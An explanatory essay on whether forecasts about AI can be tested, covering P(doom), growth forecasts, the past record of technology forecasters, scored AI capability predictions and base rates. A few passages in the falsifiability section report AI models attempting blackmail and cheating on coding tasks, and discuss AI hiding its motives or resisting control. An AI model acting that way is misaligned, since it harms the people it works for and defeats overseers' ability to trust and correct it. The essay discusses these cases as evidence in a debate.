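Many forecasts about the effects of AI apply only if something else happens first. In a 2026 study by economists and forecasting researchers, including Tetlock, the median respondent expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, slightly faster than official forecasts. Anyone will be able to check that forecast against the official statistics. The respondents also made forecasts for a scenario in which AI progresses rapidly. If rapid progress doesn't happen, those forecasts will be neither right nor wrong.

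InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports researchers' finding that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different beliefs about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Beliefs about how fast AI would improve mattered less. Scoring forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore not resolve most of this disagreement.

One optimistic forecast is hard to test for several reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10 percent in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. The forecast can be checked only if that rapid progress happens, and not until 2050. Even then, growth of 3 percent would be consistent with it, because the expert gave a nine-in-ten chance of growth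 below 10 percent.

The same difficulty affects *P(doom)*, a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* lists Yudkowsky at roughly 95 to 100 percent, Hinton at 10 to 20 percent and Andreessen at zero, and asks what outcome would show that an estimate of 30 percent was wrong. Both extinction and survival are consistent with that estimate, since it leaves a 70 percent chance of survival.

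Calibration can't settle which estimate is right, because extinction can happen only once. The outcome would still provide some evidence, although nobody would be left to assess it if humanity went extinct. Suppose one person gives a 95 percent chance of extinction by 2100, another gives 5 percent, and humanity survives. The second person gave survival 19 times the probability that the first did, so survival is strong evidence for the second view. Between estimates of 10 and 20 percent, survival would favour the lower one by only 9 to 8.

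The Cosmos essay also explains that laboratory results do not test these conclusions, because no tested model connects the failure rate of a safety technique to the chance of extinction. Early in the COVID pandemic, by contrast, researchers could put hospital admissions data into models that predicted deaths, then compare the predictions with actual deaths. The essay recommends testing narrower claims instead, such as whether a particular kind of training produces deceptive behaviour.

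### Forecasts that change events

A forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. AI and Faith's *A Guide to Reading AI Speculative Pieces* attributes a dip in the stock market to a February 2026 scenario by Citrini Research about economic instability from job automation. It is hard to prove that one document moved a market, but a forecast of instability could help cause it by frightening investors.

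Warnings can prevent or delay what they predict. Suppose governments took the AI Futures Project's advice and delayed superintelligence until 2040. Its earlier forecasts of superintelligence around 2027 would then have the wrong date, but nobody would know whether they would have been right if governments had done nothing. The project's forecasts now assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That is sensible, but before people can score the forecasts, they must agree on whether a substantial slowdown occurred and whether it was deliberate.

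### Evidence inside companies and weak feedback

Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies own the most informative records of how much AI speeds up AI research, such as internal productivity measures and logs of code changes.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecasts largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. All the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and people outside the company lack the records to narrow that range.

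Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved since then, but better tools would not necessarily make programmers better at judging their own speed.

Another weakness of public AI tests, called benchmarks, is that they *saturate*, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish between good systems. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, came out in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43 percent. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, close to human experts, and later systems clustered in the high 80s. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years now saturate within months.

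The people who make the tests may also depend on the companies whose systems they test. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Outsiders had less reason to trust the score as a result, although this doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

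Forecasters do get feedback on short-term questions about what AI can do. In spring 2026, the institute's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI system would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. In May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for one system. Todd (2026) scored many such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

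Results on short-range questions haven't shown whose long-range views to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected AGI soon did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it much later. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers know the technology but have little practice at forecasting, whereas superforecasters have a proven record on short-range questions but usually know less about AI. No data show which kind of expertise matters more for predicting AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has been resolved.

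Their RAND report therefore compares the field to early climate modelling, when the stakes were high but the models could rarely be checked. Besides compute trends, it rates investment and the general movement towards earlier dates as fairly robust signals. It gives its lowest rating to predictions of a particular year and forecasts of economic effects, the two kinds of claim that people most often want to use.

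### The dispute over falsifiability

Some critics go further and say that predictions of catastrophe cannot be tested even in principle. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the best-known recent version of this argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say that its work will destroy the world. They were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that AI trained with anything like present methods will develop preferences very different from human ones and, once it is more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

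In their Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues object that a theory about training should also make predictions about the systems that exist now. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness shows little about its motives, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

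Yudkowsky and Soares cite current systems, including Claude models that attempted blackmail or cheated on coding tasks, and say these cases fit their theory of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are typically human. But people help, obey, lie and kill, so a theory of "human drives" could also explain almost any behaviour, which is the fault Barnett and colleagues find in the "alien drives" theory.

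The essay also calls the theory untestable while arguing that the evidence counts against it, since AI systems talk to millions of people every day and rarely plot to kill anyone. These claims can't both be true of the same version of the theory. The complaint is more convincing if it means that the theory's defenders replace a testable version with an untestable one.

Barnett had made a similar complaint before, and one defender replied that people who expect catastrophe had made many testable predictions, such as that AGI would come within our lifetimes and would act like a single agent rather than a tool. These predictions set them apart from people who doubted such AI, but not from people who expected it and thought it would turn out well. The defender argued that when two theories predict the same things, neither is more falsifiable than the other. A critic disagreed, arguing that a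 theory risks being proved wrong only if it rules out some outcomes.

Another reply depends on the book's distinction between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could and the safety measures must already work. On this view, success with weak models is little evidence about the one attempt that matters. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the change will be so sharp. They expect a middle period in which AI, like a large company today, can resist control in some ways but can't take over the world, and in which engineers can find and correct problems. People could observe how long that period lasts.

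The book's central claim is untested but falsifiable. It would be shown false if people built superintelligence with present methods and lived alongside it for decades, but running that test would kill everyone if the claim is true.

A claim is untestable only if its defenders would be just as confident whatever happened. According to probability theory, a person's confidence now should equal the average of their confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose someone is 50 percent sure that AI has alien motives and sees a 20 percent chance that next year's tests will reveal them. If finding them would raise that confidence to 90 percent, then not finding them must lower it to 40 percent, because 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50. So anyone who counts blackmail in a test as evidence for alien motives must count its absence as evidence against them,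 though that evidence may be very weak if AI is good at hiding its motives.

### Hopeful and sceptical claims

Hopeful claims can fail the same check. If someone treats every success of AI as a step towards abundance and every failure as a delay, no outcome could prove them wrong. Andreessen's estimate of zero percent is worse, because no evidence can change a probability of exactly zero or 100 percent.

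Sceptics can protect their views in similar ways. Sarma and colleagues find that data on adoption can support either side. For example, a study of the Danish labour market found very small effects through early 2024. A sceptic can take this as a sign that AI spreads slowly, while an enthusiast can cite the *productivity J-curve*, the idea that a major technology shows little benefit until firms have reorganised around it. Neither reading is testable until someone says how long the delay may last.

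Narayanan's forecast of gradual change "unless and until" there is a discontinuity has a related weakness, because he could treat any sudden change as the exception. The forecast would be easier to test if he said how fast the economy would have to grow, and by what year, to contradict it. The researchers who expected METR's trend to level off in early 2026 gave a date, so people could find out within months that they were wrong about the timing.

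### What can be tested, and when

The table sorts the parts of a typical argument by when evidence could settle them.

| When | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Already tested | AI can complete software tasks that take people several hours | METR's measurements |
| Already tested | Companies would greatly increase the computing power they use to train AI | Data on spending and training runs |
| Within a few years | AI makes AI research several times faster | Company records that outsiders can check |
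| Within a few years | Safety methods keep working as AI becomes more capable | Repeated tests on successive models |
| Within a few years | AI raises economic growth well above its usual rate by 2030 | Official statistics |
| Only by the outcome | Superintelligence would kill everyone, or would remain under human control | What happens after someone builds it |
| Only by the outcome | Superintelligence would bring abundance to everyone | Living standards after people have used it widely |
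| Only by the outcome | Society will take decades to absorb advanced AI | The whole period of adoption |

The last claim differs from the others in its group because it could be proved wrong early. If AI transformed most of the economy in five years, the sceptics would clearly be wrong, but it would take decades to show that they were right. A prediction of radical transformation within ten years could be confirmed at any time in that period, and would be proved wrong if the ten years passed without one. A prediction that superintelligence will kill everyone, with no date for when someone will build it, has no such deadline.

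## How accurate have past forecasts been?

Many predictions about technology had deadlines that have now passed, and several researchers have checked them. The share they judged correct ranges from 3 percent to more than 75 percent. Much of that variation comes from how the researchers chose and judged the predictions. AI forecasts from the past few years are easier to judge because many specify a test, a score and a date.

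### Long-range forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included satellite broadcasts direct to homes, widespread use of computers in business, human hibernation lasting months or years, and mining with nuclear explosives. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of experts to assess these forecasts.

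*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight judges separately rated each of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the judges wonder what the two had been thinking. About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but no other field did better than 50 percent. Albright wondered whether Moore's law had made computing easier to predict.

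Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations in the book and described them as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between one to five and five to one, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If the 100 main forecasts were more likely than those, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of them a chance above 83 percent, and should have expected more than 83 to come true.

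Open Philanthropy later commissioned a larger study to learn how far it could rely on long-range forecasts when deciding what to fund. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined 769 forecasts from 16 documents, all looking ahead ten years or more, and could check 435 of them. A forecast without an explicit date range succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A 1990 prediction about 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. In total, 152 forecasts, or 35 percent of those checked, succeeded. The rate was 41 percent for population, 37 percent for technology and 18 percent for the economy.

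Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, and those based on expert opinion only 16 percent. This comparison is limited because nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report. The three documents that extrapolated trends scored 20, 43 and 68 percent, so accuracy also depended a good deal on the forecaster and the subject. Forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as ten-year forecasts. This may be partly because a 30-year forecast counted as correct if it was off by up to nine years, but a ten-year forecast only if it was off by up to three.

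An earlier study by the same firm, limited to technology, did find that accuracy fell as the time horizon grew. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared nine features of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods predicted the timing better. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Predictions about computers and robots did better than others, as they had in Albright's study, though Fye and colleagues could not explain why. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a follow-up that checked the outcomes of 1,055 forecasts and again found that those based on numerical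 trends and those with short horizons did better.

The most favourable result concerns military technology. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti checked predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put the accuracy of those predictions at 76 percent or better, depending on what counts as accurate.

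### Science fiction writers and futurists

Karnofsky wanted to examine people who hadn't been picked for being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction, and asked a research firm, Arb Research, to score the predictions in their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of that non-fiction. The table gives the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead, as Karnofsky reports them in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The last column adds a stricter count.

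| Writer | Correct | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Share correct, leaving out unclear cases | Share correct, counting unclear cases as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were safe, such as his prediction that nobody would travel through time. Heinlein got one right of the 17 predictions that Arb considered difficult and could clearly mark as right or wrong.

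Karnofsky calls the overall record fine, and Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, says the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky also argues that people have put far more work into forecasts of transformative AI than into these casual predictions, so the AI forecasts deserve more trust. But *The Year 2000* drew on five years of work at a think tank and scored about the same as Asimov and Clarke.

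The blogger Dan Luu judged futurists much more harshly. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found most of their predictions too vague or too distant to score. Among the three futurists he could score, the business futurist Patrick Dixon got 10 percent right, Kurzweil 7 percent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. Luu's main complaint is that futurists apply one big idea to every subject without learning much about any of them. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year annually, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year annually. Luu points out that the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

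The people with better records in Luu's study knew their subjects in detail and examined their own mistakes. However, Luu chose them from memory after the futurists had done badly, and he admits this could bias the comparison. Linch (2022) notes in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* that Luu also sees the futurists' record as evidence against current attempts to predict the far future, the kind of work Karnofsky was defending.

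### Why the verdicts differ

Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on who grades his predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86 percent accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu graded the list Diamandis cited and got 7 percent. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. They found that his predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false, but that his false predictions for 2019 outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

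Vague wording gives graders a lot of freedom in deciding whether a forecast came true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a prediction from a 1964 RAND report that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether it came true depends on how often forecasts can be wrong and still count as reliable. The report also predicted that soldiers would have light rocket weapons by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. Mullins and her colleagues assumed that they must have misunderstood this prediction.

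Graders can disagree even about a precise forecast. In 1972 forecasters predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The level in 2000 was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The prediction was wrong about 2000, but it would count as correct under the 30 percent rule, which allows a 28-year forecast to miss by about eight years.

A forecaster can also get a high score by choosing easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who made extreme claims. Luu observes that this method will never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. To tell skill from caution, people need to know how a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have done on the same questions. Muehlhauser found that studies of old forecasts rarely allow this comparison. Mullins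 found that every forecasting method she studied did better than random guessing, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how she modelled the guesses.

Old forecasts also rarely came with probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser concluded that it is hard to learn much from them about whether long-range forecasting works. That seems right about the exact percentages. But no study of general technology forecasts gives much support for being nearly certain about the details of the world several decades ahead.

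### Forecasts of what AI can do

Early predictions about AI itself were no more dependable. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both most often said that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

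Forecasters then began to ask about narrower achievements with clear results. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3 percent and subject experts at 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

A different group did much better on questions about 2025. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts from 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a project that publishes explanations of AI. The project recruited them mainly through social media and its monthly newsletter. Most had limited experience in AI, and half expected that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

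| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
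| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests of ability, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating, from medium to high, of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would look dangerous. The AI Futures Project and the AI Digest helped write the review, but most of the results are published scores that anyone can check.

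The Forecasting Research Institute chose its expert panel, LEAP, more carefully. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere who make precise forecasts every month. Narayanan and Tetlock co-wrote the report, so people who expect slow change helped to design the questions. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also surveys superforecasters and the public, and plans to continue for three years.

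Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored some of its forecasts in October 2026 along with his own. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, again well above average. AI reached 53 percent a year early.

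In Todd's assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he had misread how test scores rise. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 percent in one period, steady progress should take it from 10 to 20 percent in a later one, but he had expected closer to 12 percent.

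The FrontierMath forecasts show how much the choice of forecasters can matter, which a verdict on forecasters in general would hide. Around the start of 2025, the 421 people in Epoch AI's review predicted that AI would score 40 percent by the end of that year. Several months later, Todd predicted a lower score for a date a year beyond that, and he was still one of the more optimistic people on his panel.

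The largest error was about new mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 and has now published the results. The researchers' median date for AI solving an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set with a million-dollar prize for each, was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by its AI agents that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected producing new ideas to be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems whose answers people already knew.

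Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw this. In July 2025 he predicted major results from AI in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, called the prediction "pure fantasy". But Marcus had correctly predicted that, by the end of 2025, no single AI system would have completed more than four of the tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up.

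Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of public statements, gives almost the opposite impression from Todd's article, because most of its predictions about 2025 overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months. Taylor marks Musk's prediction as mostly false and Amodei's as false in the sense that matters. Another person gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which was also wrong, but by only about nine months.

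The two articles disagree mainly because they sample different people. Todd relies on panels whose members all answered the same questions. Taylor collected striking statements about the near future, and she points out that people who make such statements are more likely to expect impressive AI. Her entries are also harder to score, because there is no agreed test for "smarter than any single human", whereas anyone can compare a predicted FrontierMath score with the real one.

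To avoid relying on easy questions, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) chose two tasks in each of five areas in January 2026. In each area, it gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing one task by the end of the year and a 20 percent chance of managing the other. By August AI had done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and earning a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. It had also come close to one of the harder tasks, writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal. It had proved the kind of result such a paper needs, but people doubted that it could explain the work well enough on its own. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

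The author estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, but warned that tasks with clear rules are easier than most for AI. The author used two AI models for much of the marking but made the final decisions. The models' answers sometimes differed, for instance on whether AI could already plan a child's birthday party.

### *AI 2027* and "What 2026 Looks Like"

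*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for people to compare it with events while the scenario was still under way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February that progress on their measures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, so a year of real progress equals about eight months in the scenario. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 percent, based on a preliminary analysis.

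The overall figure hides large differences between predictions. In the scenario, AI improved from 72 to 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real system reached 74.5 percent, achieving less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue, however, reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year by September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in *AI 2027*.

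The result also depends on the graders' decisions. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65 percent by averaging over categories of predictions, but 75 percent by averaging over individual predictions, a difference as large as the July revision. Progress on METR's time horizon was 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of their model, but only 66 percent of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error. They reported all these figures and published a spreadsheet of their decisions, so readers can redo the grading with different choices. Even so, it would be better if someone with no stake in the scenario did the grading.

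Most of the predictions that made *AI 2027* famous have not yet been graded. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65 percent of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. At 75 percent, the same calculation gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume that the rest of the scenario will be as accurate as its opening months. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected later dates because growth in computing power and staff would probably slow.

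Kokotajlo's earlier essay "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, covers a longer period, and the dates of all its predictions have now arrived. He went through it with an interviewer from Asterisk magazine in Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted that training a leading model would cost more than $100 million by 2023 and that revenue would cover it. He had also expected the United States and China to fight over computer chips in 2024, but the fight began in 2022. For 2025 he predicted that developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer in organised groups, which is a fair description of today's AI agents. He expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant, with hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, and by his count billions now do.

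He asked what the obvious next step would be once a given technology existed. This method worked less well for physical construction and politics. He overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories, and predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also predicted that a flood of AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet by 2026, with American liberals and conservatives using separate technology. Collier said this basically had not happened.

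Kokotajlo mostly agreed, but he added that AI propaganda might be having as large an effect as he had predicted without anyone noticing. If so, nobody can score that part of the forecast. His other large misses were easier to identify, though he might have spent less time on them if an interviewer hadn't asked. The essay is still impressive, but he is better known than other people who wrote about the future of AI in 2021 partly because he got so much right, so a fairer test of the method would include everyone who used it.

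### Abilities and consequences

Most of these forecasts underestimated what AI would be able to do. The exceptions include *AI 2027*, the statements in Taylor's collection and the forecast for SWE-bench Verified. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them at the time, reports that they were right. Kokotajlo also wrote in 2021 that AI would not raise GDP growth in 2026.

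Narrower economic forecasts were too low. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Revenue can grow fast without much effect on the economy as a whole, because $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of American GDP.

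Predicting no large change in GDP yet was safe, like most of Caplan's bets. Kokotajlo and Narayanan both expected that outcome, though they disagree about almost everything that comes next, so it cannot show which of them is right. It should not count as a victory for people who expect AI to have slow effects.

Correct forecasts of AI's abilities have a similar limit, because they don't show how likely those abilities are to cause a catastrophe. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by 2030, and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe if it can. Together, these estimates add 5 percentage points to the overall risk. If AI does gain that ability by 2030, the contribution rises to 10 points. The correct forecast is evidence of a higher overall risk, but it doesn't change the estimated 10 percent chance of a catastrophe if AI has the ability, which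 is the number people disagree about most.

The forecasters' successes are also correlated. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld largely rise and fall with scores on the tests of programming and AI research, probably because they depend on the same general ability. Correctly predicting fast progress on five tests is therefore much weaker evidence of forecasting skill than being right about five unrelated matters.

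People who are good at predicting technology may not be equally good at predicting what it will do to society. In Mullins's study, forecasts about the economy succeeded half as often as forecasts about technology, though the economic forecasters also relied more on methods that did poorly elsewhere. Kokotajlo foresaw the chatbots but not how governments, companies and voters would respond to them. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from is scarcer. Better data could improve forecasts of revenue and adoption, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to collect data on.

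The record so far can settle little. In a 2025 prediction included in Taylor's collection, Matthew Barnett, who called stories of AI doom unfalsifiable, said *AI 2027* would look roughly correct until around 2029. But he expected American economic growth to stay below 15 percent in every year until then, and the share of adults in the labour force to remain at least half its current level. If he is right, the scenario could match events for another two years or more without showing whether its ending will come true.

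## What can base rates say about a technology without precedent?

Another way to judge a claim about the future is to ask how often similar things have happened. This frequency is the *base rate*, and the past cases it comes from are the *reference class*. For example, a car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Nobody has yet built AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, so forecasters have to compare it with something else.

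### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of base rates in the 1970s, after assembling a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. He recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that, after about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the draft would take to finish. All the answers fell between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight more years to finish, and nobody used it.

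Fox had known about the other teams all along, but his own estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's. They had all taken what Kahneman calls the *inside view*, estimating from the plan and the progress so far. Taking the *outside view* means setting those details aside and looking at how comparable cases turned out. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

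Kahneman recommends using the base rate as a baseline and adjusting it as people learn more about the case. The best first guess at the height of a woman in New York is the average for women in the city, but the guess should go up if her son plays centre for his school's basketball team. Kahneman also admits that the base rate's accuracy in the textbook project was a fluke.

### How the answer depends on the comparison

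Fox had several very similar projects to draw on. For advanced AI, people have proposed comparisons that have little in common.

| Reference class | Examples | What it suggests about AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity, computers | Large effects after decades | AI might speed up its own adoption |
| Jumps in economic growth | Farming, industry | Growth could become many times faster | Very few cases and poor data |
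| Predictions of doom or utopia | Prophecies, fears about new inventions | The prediction will fail | It ignores the reasons behind each prediction |
| More capable groups meeting less capable ones | Modern humans and Neanderthals | The weaker side may lose badly | People design AI and can shape what it does |

Narayanan and Kapoor favour the first comparison and point to electricity's delay of nearly 40 years. Steam power had its largest effect on British productivity about a century after James Watt patented his engine in 1769. Computers were faster, with American productivity growth picking up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. A forecaster could average these delays or conclude that they are shrinking, but three cases are too few to show which is better.

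The economist Robin Hanson used jumps in growth instead. Yudkowsky (2010) quotes his figures in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Human hunters doubled in number about every 230,000 years and farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Farming therefore grew about 270 times as fast as hunting, and industry grows 57 times as fast as farming. Another jump within that range would cut the doubling time to between three and 14 weeks. Hanson himself calculated one to two weeks.

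The result also depends on how much of the past a forecaster includes. World economic growth has been a few percent a year for two centuries, but over thousands of years it has mostly accelerated. Karnofsky cites a projection of that longer trend in which explosive growth begins between 2043 and 2065. Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy) *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* concludes more modestly that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another increase in the growth rate. That seems right, but it doesn't make an increase likely. The early data are also very poor. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built a long-run growth model conceded that sophisticated mathematics might offer no more insight than a verbal argument.

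A blogger called taw put the singularity in a third class, beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave these a success rate of zero. *The doomers were right*, by algon33, responds to a popular version of the argument, which says that people once warned that books would ruin memory, coffee shops would destroy the social order and machines would put textile workers out of work, yet civilisation thrived. But the last warning was correct for Britain's handloom weavers, who lost their work to power looms. Whether such a prediction counts as a failure depends on whether it was about one trade or the whole of society.

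A success rate of zero is even less informative for predictions of human extinction. If one had come true, nobody would be left to count it, so anyone who checks the record will find only failures. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) takes the large number of expected technological apocalypses as a sign of a common social pattern, but treats the plausibility of any particular one as a separate question. The pattern is a good reason to ask for evidence, but we still have to examine that evidence.

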